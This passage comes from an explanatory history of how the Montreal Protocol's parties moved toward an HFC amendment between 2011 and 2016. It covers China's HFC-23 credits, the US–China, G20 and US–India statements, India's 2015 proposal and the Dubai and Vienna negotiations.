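The carbon credits brought in much more money. *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, published in late 2011 by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the cost of destroying HFC-23 at about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The resulting credits had sold for an average of €12 each, roughly 70 times as much. The Chinese government taxed income from the credits at 65 percent.

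Estimates of what China collected differ widely. The Environmental Investigation Agency put the total at $1.3 billion by late 2011, and at more than $1.7 billion by 2012 in *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*. According to the agency's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*, the government claimed to hold $700 million. Even the lowest figure is nearly twice the maximum the Fund offered in 2013.

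European companies had bought many of these credits to meet their own emission limits. The European Commission banned them in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) because such high returns encouraged factories to make more HCFC-22 than they otherwise would, while European governments were paying through the Multilateral Fund to phase it out.

The last day for using the credits came less than six weeks before the Sunnylands summit, which looks like strong evidence for the money explanation. But China had known about the ban for more than two years. EU governments decided on it on January 21, 2011, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *EU bans industrial gas credits from the ETS* (2011), and the Commission adopted the regulation that June. The money explanation could still be right, because a government earning this much had good reason to hold out until the market closed.

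A bigger problem is that Sinochem Lantian's profits on HFC-134a did not depend on the credits, and the Sunnylands sentence is about HFCs in general. China's first reaction to the ban was also uncooperative. In 2011 an official of the state fund that managed the credit income said that producers would stop incinerating HFC-23 if they could not sell credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Explosion of HFC-23 super greenhouse gases is expected*, published two weeks after the summit, reports that many Chinese and Indian plants were releasing the gas or threatening to release it unless someone paid them.

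The end of the credits probably removed one obstacle. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China blocked a North American plan in 2009 and 2010 under which the Protocol would have paid the cost of destroying HFC-23 at plants that earned no credits. That offer was unattractive while credits sold for 70 times the cost of destruction, but by May 2013 few other offers were left. The North American amendment covered HFC-23 along with the other HFCs, so China now had less to lose from discussing it.

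### A good first summit

Xi had been president for less than three months, and both governments wanted the meeting to go well. Donilon explained that the administration had been looking for an early meeting in a relaxed setting, according to the Sunnylands estate's website. Obama said in his opening remarks, published on the US government's govinfo site, that the decision to meet so early showed how important the relationship was. Xi often spoke of a "new model of major power relations". Stern took this to mean a harmonious relationship in which the United States did not try to prevent China's rise, according to RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a critical review of his memoir.

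The rest of the agenda was less promising. Obama (2013), in *Remarks Following a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*, mentioned North Korea and cyberspace first among the subjects of his opening session with Xi, and the two governments were in open dispute over cyberspying. They needed something to announce, and Stern told Georgetown University that the HFC agreement became "the single biggest deliverable" of the meeting. Stern had suggested to Xie as early as 2009 that climate change could be a positive part of a relationship with many conflicts. Obama also had reasons at home to want an agreement. He had promised to act on climate change if Congress would not, and environmental groups were complaining about how little he had done.

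This explanation fits the dates best. The April statement did not mention HFCs, the administration announced the summit on May 20, and Stern and Xie were working on the text by the end of that month. It also fits the agreement's content, because negotiators with about a week to produce something for two presidents to announce would naturally leave out schedules and money.

But the wish for a good summit does not explain the choice of HFCs, since the two governments could instead have announced something on clean energy, which the April working group already covered and no Chinese industry was fighting. They were able to choose HFCs because the NDRC had already begun to press the chemical companies, and because Xie knew the ozone treaty well enough to judge what the sentence would commit China to.

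## September 2013: the G20 statement and the deadlock that followed it

Three months after Sunnylands, Obama and Xi met again at the St Petersburg summit of the G20, a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union. On September 6, 2013, they reached a second agreement on HFCs. The same day, the G20 leaders included a sentence about the gases in their declaration. The White House's *United States, China, and Leaders of G-20 Countries Announce Historic Progress* (2013) presented the two texts together. The texts committed governments to quite different things, and neither led to formal negotiations when the Protocol's parties met in Bangkok six weeks later.

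### Two texts from St Petersburg

The US–China agreement repeats the Sunnylands sentence and adds a "next step". The presidents wanted the Protocol's parties to set up an open-ended contact group (one that any party could join). It would discuss financial and technology support for developing countries, cost-effectiveness, the safety of substitutes, environmental benefits and an amendment.

On paper this was a concession by China, whose delegates had resisted such a group for years. But the presidents set no date for the group. They put money first and the amendment last on their list of subjects to discuss, and they did not say that they would support an amendment.

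The G20 (2013) declaration deals with HFCs in paragraph 101 of 114. It repeats the Sunnylands phrase about the Protocol's expertise and institutions, but does not mention a contact group, an amendment or funding. The leaders supported a phase-down "based on the examination of economically viable and technically feasible alternatives", a condition that neither US–China text contains.

The leaders did not specify who would examine the alternatives, by when, how cheap a substitute had to be, or whether it had to work in very hot places. Saudi Arabia and India could therefore sign and go on arguing that substitutes were not ready, and India could also keep its legal objection. In the declaration, the leaders described work on HFCs as "complementary" to the UN climate convention and promised to keep the gases within the convention and the Kyoto Protocol, where India had always wanted them.

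All the G20's members endorsed this sentence, as did Ethiopia, Spain, Senegal, Brunei, Kazakhstan and Singapore, which Russia had invited to the summit. The White House's summary left out the condition about alternatives. Campaigners also interpreted the text favourably. In IGSD's *G-20 countries join US and China to support phasing down HFCs* (2013), Durwood Zaelke said the text "leaves little if any opposition to the HFC amendment". IGSD noted that Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had previously been unwilling to support an amendment.

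### The dispute over the agenda in Bangkok

When the Meeting of the Parties opened in Bangkok on October 21, India immediately asked the other delegations to delete the amendment proposals from the agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 October 2013* (2013) lists Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Cuba and Libya as supporting India. Radhakrishnan's *Montreal Protocol* (2013) quotes A. Duraisamy, the head of India's delegation, as saying that the parties had discussed the subject many times without agreeing and that it did not belong in an ozone treaty.

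UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013) records that the delegate who raised the objection also called the amendment a political issue and wanted the parties to leave it alone until there was political agreement. The proponents thought their leaders had just reached that agreement. Eleven delegations, seven of them African, defended the agenda item. The custom of deciding by consensus usually helped the objectors, but this time the co-chair kept the item because there was no consensus to remove it.

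### Who opposed a contact group

The parties debated the contact group the next day. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 October 2013* (2013) lists 12 countries that opposed it: China, Indonesia, Argentina, Brazil, Venezuela, Libya, Iran and five Gulf Arab states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). India and Cuba argued that HFCs fell outside the Protocol. Malaysia wanted more time and no contact group.

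Six of these governments belonged to the G20: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In September, all six, including the three that IGSD had singled out as converts, had endorsed the use of the Protocol's institutions.

Japan, Australia, the European Union, the African Group, Bangladesh and several island states wanted a contact group. According to Down To Earth's *South Africa, Philippines break ranks with developing nations on HFCs*, South Africa and the Philippines also called for one, the Philippines for the first time. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports only that South Africa asked who would pay and whether HFCs would leave the climate convention.

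### The arguments against it

Several opponents based their objections on the issue that the G20 condition had left open. They complained that substitutes were scarce, expensive and sometimes toxic or flammable, and that they were already struggling to give up HCFCs. Down To Earth's *No decision taken on setting up contact group to formally discuss* adds that patents raised the price of hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of refrigerants that warm the climate very little.

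Canada replied that the technical panel had found enough alternatives, in use or in development, to allow significant reductions by 2020. It also pointed out that the Protocol worked slowly, since the parties had added HCFCs in 1992 but developing countries did not face their first limit until 2013. This was a good answer, because such a long delay would give substitutes time to improve.

India dismissed the September texts. Its delegate called the G20 statement a general declaration that did not change the fact that the climate treaties already covered HFCs. That was a fair reading, since the leaders had promised to keep HFCs in those treaties. Later in the debate he claimed that no international or bilateral forum had specifically proposed a phase-down under the Protocol. This was harder to defend, although the G20 leaders had avoided the word "amendment". Canada's delegate said he found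 it difficult to understand how countries could refuse to discuss using the Protocol's institutions when their leaders supported doing so.

India also used a leaders' deal as a reason to wait. Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had agreed in late September to set up a task force on HFCs, and India considered any action premature until that group had finished. The Indian delegate told the meeting that the United States had imposed the task force on his country, and the American delegate answered that India had suggested it.

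A more serious legal difficulty was that the Kyoto Protocol covers only greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control, so adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol might have removed them from Kyoto. The North American proposal included an article meant to prevent this, but some parties doubted that it would work. One delegate, whom UNEP does not name, preferred a separate treaty for HFCs. As a precedent, he said that governments could have dealt with mercury under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste but had just adopted a new convention instead.

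India also complained that two of the three North American governments proposing the amendment were outside the Kyoto Protocol. The United States had never ratified it, and Canada had withdrawn. Several developing countries told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that rich countries wanted them to cut greenhouse gases under the ozone treaty while refusing to act under the climate treaty. These complaints help explain why so many delegates distrusted the proposal, though they don't show that it was a bad one.

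### The quarrel over closing HCFC plants

A separate dispute that week gave developing countries reason to worry about money. India and Argentina wanted the Multilateral Fund to pay for closing HCFC factories, including "swing plants", which could make either CFCs or HCFCs. India argued that the faster phase-out agreed in 2007 would shut these plants early and that their owners deserved compensation for lost profits. Donors replied that the parties had already agreed on a fixed total for closing such plants and would not pay again when the owners stopped making HCFCs.

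The parties readily set up a contact group on this question, but the group could not agree. India then said it would have to notify the secretariat that it might miss its HCFC limits. Its delegates also argued that "incremental" funding would not be enough for HFCs and that the Fund would have to pay the full cost of the transition.

China sympathized. According to Down To Earth, its delegate called the funding of production facilities a serious concern for developing countries and complained that the HFC amendments had received much more attention than this issue.

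### What China did

China opposed a contact group at the meeting, although Xi had agreed to seek one 46 days earlier. Down To Earth reports that China asked instead for a discussion group, whose talks would not be binding.

Chinese delegates were more constructive once that group met. They supported further study of refrigerants for hot regions and said hydrocarbons could work there if governments recognized a common safety standard. They also criticized the Multilateral Fund's procedures and wanted the climate treaties to send the Protocol "a clear message" on HFCs. At the ministerial session, China said it was willing to agree on a multilateral solution, in almost the same words as the last sentence of the September agreement. It did not mention the contact group, which appeared in the agreement's second-to-last sentence.

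A Chinese delegate told Down To Earth that the reason for refusing a contact group was money. The leaders had made a political statement, she said, but developed countries had yet to make a "strong commitment" to pay, and Chinese industry might not be able to afford the change. Her explanation fits the September 6 text, which lists financial support first among the subjects for discussion. However, the presidents had meant the contact group to discuss financial support, so a lack of it was an odd reason to refuse the group.

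China may have distinguished between a group on all the relevant issues and one on the amendments alone. UNEP's report quotes an unnamed delegate who thought that, until developing countries' concerns were resolved, it was inappropriate to set up a group to discuss the amendments "exclusively". If China shared this view, its delegates could claim to be consistent with the September agreement, though barely. The United States, Canada and Mexico had already explained that a contact group would not necessarily negotiate the amendments.

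Another possible explanation is that the environment ministry usually led the ozone delegation, while the NDRC had negotiated the Sunnylands agreement. China also had little to gain from breaking with India and Brazil while they were still holding out. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### What the meeting agreed instead

The parties revived an informal discussion group that had first met in June. The group discussed technology, money and law over three sessions but agreed on nothing. IGSD's *Steady March Towards Action on Reducing HFCs Under Montreal Protocol* (2013) stresses that the group could now consider the G20 statement, and describes the parties as near consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates left with the impression that an amendment was "still a long way off". The Bulletin's account is more convincing, given how many governments had just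 refused a contact group.

The most useful result was a study by the technical panel. Supporters cited the G20 text when they asked the panel for more information on alternatives, and the leaders' condition called for an examination. The European Union wanted the panel to estimate the costs and benefits of an HFC phase-down. India objected to any assessment of HFCs, so the parties settled on scenarios for "avoiding" substitutes with a high global warming potential, which in practice meant mainly HFCs. They also agreed to hold a workshop on HFCs in 2014.

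### The later statements

The G20 leaders did not build on their 2013 text. Australia hosted the next summit, in Brisbane in November 2014. According to *Sticking to the Core, Ignoring the Current* (Bracht and Kulik, 2014), Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, wanted a communiqué that dealt only with the economy. The G20 (2014) communiqué has a paragraph on climate change, but it does not mention HFCs. The leaders left them out again in Antalya in 2015. In Hangzhou in September 2016, they said only that they looked forward to a successful outcome under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties were due to meet in Kigali five weeks later.

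In the US-China climate announcement of November 2014, Obama and Xi repeated what they had agreed in St Petersburg and added a plan to work together to begin reducing the use of HFCs with a high global warming potential. In September 2015 both countries promised further measures at home. China promised to control its HFC-23 emissions effectively by 2020, which it had already pledged in its national climate plan that June.

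The presidents did not commit to adopting an amendment until March 2016, when they pledged to work for one that year. The Protocol's parties had already set the same goal in the Dubai pathway, so the presidents were following the treaty body. Their September 2016 statement was the first of the joint statements to take a position on the terms the parties still had to settle. It called for an early freeze year for developing countries, an early first cut by developed countries and more money from donors.

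### How much the statements changed

The statements gave the proponents better arguments. In Bangkok the United States, Canada and Micronesia all cited them, and Micronesia's delegate claimed that the leaders of the largest countries had given the parties a mandate. The statements also made it harder to argue that the Protocol had no role at all, but they did not settle which treaty should cover HFCs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that in the climate talks China had recently joined India and others in opposing action on HFCs under the Protocol.

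The statements also did not soon change how delegations behaved. Down To Earth's *Discussions on HFCs at Montreal Protocol* reports that in Paris in November 2014, the parties again created only an informal group, which had no fruitful debate. Down To Earth's *No consensus on HFCs at Montreal Protocol meet*, apparently about the same meeting, says that China stayed silent until many others had objected to a contact group, then reminded everyone that the parties decide by consensus. Sawant's *Amending the Montreal Protocol* reports that Saudi Arabia was still contesting the agenda in April 2015. The parties did not agree on a mandate for a contact group until November 2015, 26 months after Obama and Xi had called for one.

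The leaders' signatures made open refusal more embarrassing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin pointed out that India had signed the G20 statement and then taken a contrary position in Bangkok. IEAGHG, a research program on greenhouse gas technology, wrote that India "shouldered most of the blame" for the result. China had made a more specific promise than India and had also opposed the contact group, though more quietly.

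## 2013 to 2015: how the United States and India came to negotiate

The task force that India cited in Bangkok as a reason to wait was already more than two years old. Indian and American officials set it up in February 2011, at a workshop where India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, spoke. According to DNA (2011), an Indian newspaper, its members came from government, science and industry, and they had until August 1 that year to suggest options for an HFC phase-down. Ramesh called HFCs a "solution" for the ozone layer but a "problem" for the climate, and listed "new or modified international treaties" among the ways to deal with them. Nine months after the workshop, Indian delegates in Bali tried to remove the amendment proposals from the agenda.

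In September 2013 the task force still had only a draft report. Susheel Kumar, a senior official at the environment ministry, told journalists that the two countries disagreed on its "basic elements".

### Obama and Singh, September 2013

US officials used Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's upcoming visit to Washington to put pressure on India. The Hindu reported that they had asked India to accept a contact group on HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and had warned that Obama would otherwise have to raise the matter with Singh himself. India's foreign and environment ministries resisted, and the government agreed only to bilateral talks, which stayed within the negotiating limits its cabinet had set.

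Obama and Singh met on September 27. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh of India* (2013), they agreed to "immediately convene" the task force to discuss, among other things, using the Protocol's institutions to phase down HFCs. This committed India only to talks, but in the next paragraph the leaders also "supported" such approaches. The wording combines the Sunnylands sentence with the G20's condition about viable alternatives, so Singh had already agreed to most of it three weeks earlier in St Petersburg.

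The following month, India opposed a contact group in Bangkok. NRDC's *Missed Opportunity at International Talks on Dangerous HFCs* (2013) called this an apparent contradiction of Singh's statements. India's opposition contradicted the spirit of those statements more than their wording.

### Obama and Modi, September 2014

Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014 after defeating Singh's party, and made his first official visit to Washington that September. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India* (2014), the leaders recalled the earlier statements on HFCs that Singh had signed and went further.

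In 2014 the two governments recognized a "need to use" the Montreal Protocol's institutions and expertise to cut the production and consumption of HFCs. In 2013 they had treated the Protocol as one possible approach among several and had made any phase-down depend on viable alternatives. The 2014 sentence does not include that condition. Countries would continue to report the reductions under the climate convention, which preserved part of India's old position.

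Obama and Modi included the concern about alternatives in the task force's instructions. They pledged to "urgently arrange" a meeting of the task force before the Protocol's parties next met, to discuss the safety and cost of new technologies and commercial access to them. After that, the two countries would cooperate on unspecified "next steps". The leaders did not mention a contact group, an amendment, a date or any money for HFCs.

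The negotiations behind this text were difficult. *India might agree to discuss HFCs under Montreal Protocol* (Sawant, 2014) reports that the United States tried to tie a clean energy agreement to concessions on HFCs. India's environment ministry complained that the Americans were trying to bypass it, and the minister, Prakash Javadekar, at first rejected the deal. The clean energy package included up to $1 billion in US Export-Import Bank loans for renewable energy. The leaders noted that this lending would boost American exports, so the loans did little to compensate India for giving up HFCs.

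Indian officials quickly played down the change and in effect restored the condition that the leaders had left out. One said that India would not phase down HFCs until it had access to safe and affordable alternatives, according to Eco-Business' *India agrees to US demand to discuss cut in climate-damaging HFCs*.

### Paris, then New Delhi

When the Protocol's parties met in Paris in November 2014, they again failed to open a contact group, but India behaved differently than it had in Bangkok. Javadekar attended in person. In *Moving Forward on Climate Protection*, NRDC took his attendance as a sign that India was serious about the September statement. He asked the technical panel to report each country's production and consumption of HFCs over the previous ten years, according to News Nation's *India takes positive stand on phasing down of climate damaging HFCs*. These figures would have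 helped India argue that developed countries should act first, but they would also have been useful for setting baselines. A year earlier, India had objected to any assessment of HFCs.

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Pakistan now led the resistance, arguing on principle that HFCs belonged in the climate convention. The parties did agree to hold a two-day workshop in 2015 and an extra session of their working group, with particular attention to very hot climates. That gave the proponents another formal chance, only five months later, to ask for a contact group.

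Obama visited New Delhi in January 2015. In the White House's *U.S.-India Joint Statement* (2015), he and Modi reaffirmed their September understanding and agreed to cooperate on "concrete progress in the Montreal Protocol this year". This added a vague deadline and a commitment to make progress within the Protocol itself.

Supporters of an amendment again read too much into one sentence, since Modi had still not agreed to an amendment, let alone to limits on India. IGSD's *Obama, Modi Agree to "Concrete Progress This Year" to Reduce HFCs* (2015) reports that John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser, claimed Modi's "full commitment" to a phase-down under the Protocol. Some Indian critics also read too much into it, and they disliked what they thought Modi had agreed to. *US-India bonhomie missing on climate change*, an article on the India Environment Portal, accused the government of having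 "kowtowed" to Washington.

### Whether the task force met

The September 2014 statement called for the task force to meet before the Paris conference, but it apparently did not. In a written answer to parliament on November 26, after the conference had ended, Javadekar repeated that the two countries had "pledged to urgently arrange" a meeting, but he did not say that one had taken place (Lok Sabha, *Ban on Hydro Fluoro Carbons*, 2014). He also wrote that no developed country had offered India any assistance with HFCs.

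The January 2015 statement suggests the same thing. In it, Obama and Modi listed about 30 results of their September summit, including a conference on smart cities and an agreement on a joint radar satellite mission, but none of them concerned HFCs.

The clearest evidence comes from *3 Climate and Energy Issues to Watch During the Modi-Obama State Visit*, which the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organization, published shortly before Modi's visit in June 2016. It reports that the revived task force "has not yet met", 21 months after the leaders called for an urgent meeting. During the visit, the leaders pledged to work for an amendment that year.

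NRDC's *Obama and Modi Signal a Shift Towards Action*, from January 2015, fits less well with Javadekar's account. It suggested "continued task force discussions" as a next step, as if some had already taken place. NRDC may have meant the talks before September 2013, which produced the draft report. The World Resources Institute's account is more specific and agrees with Javadekar's.

The one practical step in the bilateral statements was probably never carried out. The experts had not settled the questions about technology, so any influence the statements had on India came from changing its declared position and giving it a deadline.

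### What India wanted to protect

India's cooling industry was growing quickly from a small base. Sawant put its growth at 20 percent a year in 2014, when developed countries still used 80 percent of the world's HFCs. An early baseline would have tied India's limits to its HFC use in years when few Indian households had an air conditioner.

Indian officials also worried about patents. American companies held rights to the hydrofluoroolefins they were promoting as replacements, and the officials feared having to buy these chemicals at whatever price the companies asked. Dialogue Earth describes India's main concern as the timely availability of cheap, unpatented refrigerants. India doubted that the five-year delay the North American proposal gave developing countries would be long enough for these to appear.

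India also worried about paying for repeated conversions. Some factories had switched from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs, and would now have to switch again. Developing countries complained that the Multilateral Fund had mishandled or ignored such second and third conversions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 November 2015* (2015) explained that some felt misled, because others had pushed them to adopt HFCs and then asked them to stop just after they had invested heavily.

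Sunita Narain, who heads the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a Delhi research and campaign group, was less sympathetic to Indian industry. In *Ozone-smart, climate-cool*, published in October 2014, she argued that commercial interests drove both governments. DuPont and Honeywell wanted to sell the next patented chemical. Four Indian companies had received $82 million to stop making CFCs and later earned millions more for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from their HCFC plants. She thought these companies wanted to be paid under one treaty for adopting HFCs and then under the other for giving them up.

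Narain wanted India to skip HFCs where it could and use hydrocarbons such as propane, on which nobody held a patent. At least one Indian company was already doing so. She also wanted developed countries to phase out HFCs by 2020, much sooner than any government had proposed. But her suspicion of the producers was reasonable, and the proposal India made six months later included compensation for their lost profits.

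India also had a case for moving early that could appeal to an energy minister who did not care about HFCs. IGSD, which was campaigning for an amendment, reported that air conditioning used 40 to 60 percent of India's electricity in hot periods and often contributed to blackouts. Manufacturers had tended to make their products more efficient when they redesigned them for a new refrigerant. According to researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, better air conditioners could save India from building 120 medium-sized power plants by 2030.

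### India's own proposal

In April 2015, a few days before the extra working group session in Bangkok, India submitted its own proposed amendment. The timing fits the promise of "concrete progress" that year. Proposals were also due six months before a meeting, so April was nearly the last chance to submit one for the November meeting in Dubai.

Cooling Post's *India drops opposition to HFC phase-down* sets out the main dates alongside those in the North American text.

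| | North American proposal | Indian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries' baseline | 2011–2013 | 2013–2015 |
| Developed countries' freeze or first cut | 10 percent cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2016 |
| Developed countries' final level | 15 percent of baseline in 2036 | 15 percent in 2035 |
| Developing countries' baseline | 2011–2013 | 2028–2030 |
| Developing countries' freeze or first cut | 20 percent cut in 2026 | Freeze in 2031 |
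| Developing countries' final level | 15 percent of baseline in 2046 | 15 percent in 2050 |

India accepted the same final percentage as the United States, and for developing countries the final dates were only four years apart. But the baselines made the two proposals very different. If a country's HFC use grew by 10 percent a year, its average for 2028–2030 would be about five times its average for 2011–2013. The country could therefore finish India's phase-down still using roughly three-quarters as much as it had in 2011–2013, compared with 15 percent under the North American plan, leaving aside that plan's baseline allowance for HCFCs.

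India's financial terms were also ambitious. The Multilateral Fund normally pays agreed incremental costs, but India asked for "full conversion costs". UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) reproduces India's definition, which covers patents, technology transfer, research, building work and lost profits when a plant closes. India also wanted five years of operating costs, according to NRDC's *Progress on Climate Change*.

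Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency welcomed the proposal as a "huge step forward" but saw a serious flaw in it. She told Carbon Pulse (*India in HFC talks U-turn but “asking for a lot”, say experts*) that developing countries could expand HFC production for 15 years and then expect others to pay for converting the factories. Those payments, combined with the late baseline, would have rewarded companies for building plants that the amendment was supposed to make unnecessary.

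Indian analysts disagreed about how much the plan would achieve. In July, CSE called it "unambitious", estimating that it would cut HFC consumption by about 55 percent from business as usual, against 82 percent under CSE's own plan (Economic Times, *India's proposal to amend Montreal protocol is unambitious*, 2015). Another think tank had estimated a reduction of up to 64 percent by 2050 (Economic Times, *India's proposal on hydrofluorocarbon will reduce emissions to 64% by 2050*, 2015). By November, CSE was calling India's proposal the least ambitious of the four under discussion but the most equitable.

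### What changed once India had a text

India's proposal was a poor basis for a final agreement, but it changed the debate. India had maintained since 2009 that HFCs fell outside the Protocol, and it was now asking the parties to add them. Avipsa Mahapatra of the Environmental Investigation Agency observed that countries had moved from asking whether the Protocol should address HFCs to asking how. India's delegate in Dubai still raised the old objection that the climate convention controlled greenhouse gases, but this was now hard to present as a reason not to negotiate.

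Negotiators could now also narrow the disagreement. Delegates can compromise between two freeze years or trade an earlier date for more money, but they have much less room to compromise on whether a gas belongs in a treaty at all. The following year, India itself considered moving its baseline to 2024–2026. But India had started the bargaining from a very late date, which was a disadvantage for the proponents.

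India's proposal left the Gulf states and Pakistan without their largest ally and much more isolated. At the Bangkok session that April, China, India and Brazil were ready to engage and all 54 African countries supported negotiations, according to HuffPost. Only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Pakistan and Bahrain blocked a contact group, whereas twelve countries had opposed one in October 2013. India's proposal can't explain the whole change, since some governments had probably changed their positions before they saw it.

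### Opening the contact group

Four countries were enough to stop the group as long as everyone insisted on consensus. At the end of the Bangkok session, delegates compromised by agreeing to keep talking informally, "with a view to" setting up a contact group at their next session. They met in Vienna in June and in Paris in July.

In Paris, the full working group heard all four proposals, which came from India, North America, the island states and the European Union, while a smaller group tried to write a mandate for the contact group. Carbon Pulse reported the Environmental Investigation Agency's view that Pakistan was by then the only country seeking to block progress. The delegates ran out of time but agreed to resume before the Dubai meeting, according to the agency's *Montreal Protocol advances HFC phase-down discussions*.

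They finally agreed on the mandate in Dubai at the end of October, during a two-day session just before the Meeting of the Parties. Patrick McInerney of Australia and Rafael da Soler of Brazil led the informal talks, and several major countries helped broker the result, according to a delegation report from the Government of Taiwan. McInerney then ran the contact group with Xia Yingxian of China. Two years earlier, Brazil and China had both opposed forming one.

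The mandate, which UNEP published with the decision adopted at the end of the meeting, gave the objectors control over the order of business. The group had to find solutions to a list of "challenges", including funding, hot climates, patents and the relationship with the climate convention, before it could discuss the proposed amendments. The parties also agreed that nothing should be "considered agreed until everything is agreed", so a government could discuss solutions without giving up its right to reject the result.

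### The Dubai meeting

The United States hoped for more than talks and proposed that the parties adopt a scaled-back "Dubai amendment" that week and negotiate the rest in 2016. Micronesia also wanted an amendment at once. But many developing countries insisted on discussing their difficulties first, and several proponents of an amendment suspected these countries of trying to "run out the clock".

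In a useful discussion, developing countries described in detail how the Multilateral Fund had limited their choice of technology, underpriced some projects and neglected factories that had to convert more than once. "This is about trust building," one delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By the end of Monday, delegates on both sides were tired of listing problems, and on Tuesday the developed countries offered concessions on flexibility and funding.

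On Thursday a group of developing countries proposed an exemption for countries with very high temperatures. It would apply where no suitable substitute existed for a particular use. Each exemption would last for five years and could be renewed for another five if the technical panel still found no alternative. The parties would also postpone any non-compliance case against a country while its exemption lasted. Down To Earth reports that Saudi Arabia presented the text. The American delegate welcomed the proposal but asked which countries would qualify, and suggested those with at least one month a year above 35°C.

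The final negotiations lasted about 15 hours, mostly because one developing country kept opposing the draft decision despite a series of concessions from the others. Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the country. India had been vocal earlier in the week but said nothing in the last session of the contact group, which puzzled other delegates. Pashley (2015), in *Countries agree in principle to ban super-warming gases*, cites Durwood Zaelke of IGSD as saying that both India and the Gulf states had demanded delays. That does not identify the last holdout either. The meeting closed at 2:41 on Friday morning.

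### What the Dubai pathway promised

In UNEP's *Decision XXVII/1*, the parties agreed to work within the Protocol "to an HFC amendment in 2016". They scheduled additional meetings for that year, including an extraordinary Meeting of the Parties. They did not promise to adopt an amendment, and they set no baselines or freeze years.

Developed countries' clearest commitment was to provide additional money through the Multilateral Fund to offset developing countries' costs, but only if developing countries accepted obligations. This partly resolved the old problem of whether money or commitments should come first, although nobody named a sum. Companies that had already converted to HFCs would qualify for support on the same terms as those converting for the first time, which addressed one of India's main complaints. However, the Fund would still pay "agreed incremental costs", the formula that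 India wanted to replace.

Developing countries would also be free to decide which HFCs and industries to tackle first and which technologies to use. The Fund's executive committee would have to write this principle into its guidelines. Argentina had pressed for this kind of flexibility, and it mattered to any government that had disliked the committee's choices during the HCFC phase-out.

The parties recognized "the need for an exemption" for hot countries, but left open its length, the countries it would cover and the rules for renewing it. India got patents into the text, but only as one of the issues that needed further progress, along with conversion costs and technology transfer.

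### Why the Gulf states and Pakistan agreed

The Gulf states probably consented mainly because the other parties had recognized the need for an exemption before the Gulf states accepted any limits. The Gulf states had argued for years that substitutes worked badly in extreme heat. Pakistan could expect to benefit from the same exemption.

Holding the talks in Dubai may also have helped. The host, the United Arab Emirates, had opposed a contact group in 2013, but its environment minister now warned that further delay would undermine efforts on climate change. Greg Picker of Refrigerants Australia, an industry body, attended the talks and agreed that holding them on the home ground of some of the strongest objectors was an advantage. He called the agreement on the contact group "the bare minimum" in VASA's *Global HFC phasedown progresses in Dubai* (2015), an account in an Australian trade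 magazine.

The objectors were also isolated. By November most delegates thought an amendment would come eventually, and some pointed out that the parties could adopt one by a two-thirds vote. Consent committed the objectors to little, because a government that joined the contact group could help write the exemption and still refuse the final text. This account does not draw on Saudi or Pakistani officials' own explanations of their decisions, so it is uncertain how much each motive mattered.

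India had given up very little. A commentary in Cooling Post after the meeting noted that India's proposal still set no limits until 2031, and that India still demanded wider funding and broad concessions on patents. The parties forwarded the proposal unchanged to the 2016 meetings, along with the three rival proposals.

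## 2016: the bargain over India's later schedule

The parties had promised in the Dubai pathway to work towards an HFC amendment in 2016, but they had not agreed on any dates. India's 2015 proposal would have let developing countries increase their use of HFCs until 2031. Developed countries wanted the increase to end in 2021. In October the two sides settled on 2028 for India and nine other countries, and 2024 for the rest of the developing world, including China.

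### Obama and Modi in June

When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington again on June 7, 2016, he and Obama "resolved to work to adopt an HFC amendment in 2016", according to the White House's *Joint Statement—The United States and India* (2016). Modi had not committed to an amendment in the statements of 2014 and January 2015. India could still bargain over the terms, but the new commitment made it harder to let the year end without an agreed text.

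The leaders also aimed for donors to increase their support for the Multilateral Fund, as India wanted, and for the amendment to have an "ambitious phasedown schedule", as the United States wanted. They did not name a sum, a baseline or a freeze year.

Only one sentence of the statement, which runs to more than 40 paragraphs, concerns HFCs. In the same statement, the United States recognized India as a "Major Defense Partner" and supported its application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports. Both were valuable to India, but the text does not connect them with HFCs.

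### Vienna in July

Negotiators met in Vienna from July 15 to 23. They first had to finish work on the developing countries' difficulties listed in the Dubai pathway. In April they had agreed in principle on an exemption for very hot countries, so money was the largest remaining difficulty. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP 3)* (2016), an informal group of ten developed and eleven developing countries, including India, worked on it for three days. Shortly after 2 am on July 17, the group's facilitator announced that they had agreed on most of the kinds of cost the Fund could cover. India's delegate pointed out that these included patents on using a chemical for a particular purpose ("application" patents) as well as patents on ways of making it.

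The contact group could then turn to baselines, on which developing countries disagreed widely among themselves. Guatemala suggested 2016–2019 and Senegal 2020–2024. Kuwait wanted to wait until developed countries had completed 70 to 80 percent of their phase-down. Indonesia supported India's proposal of 2028–2030. Brazil also favored it because it left a long interval between the two sets of baselines. Mexico objected that a later baseline would delay both controls and access to the Fund.

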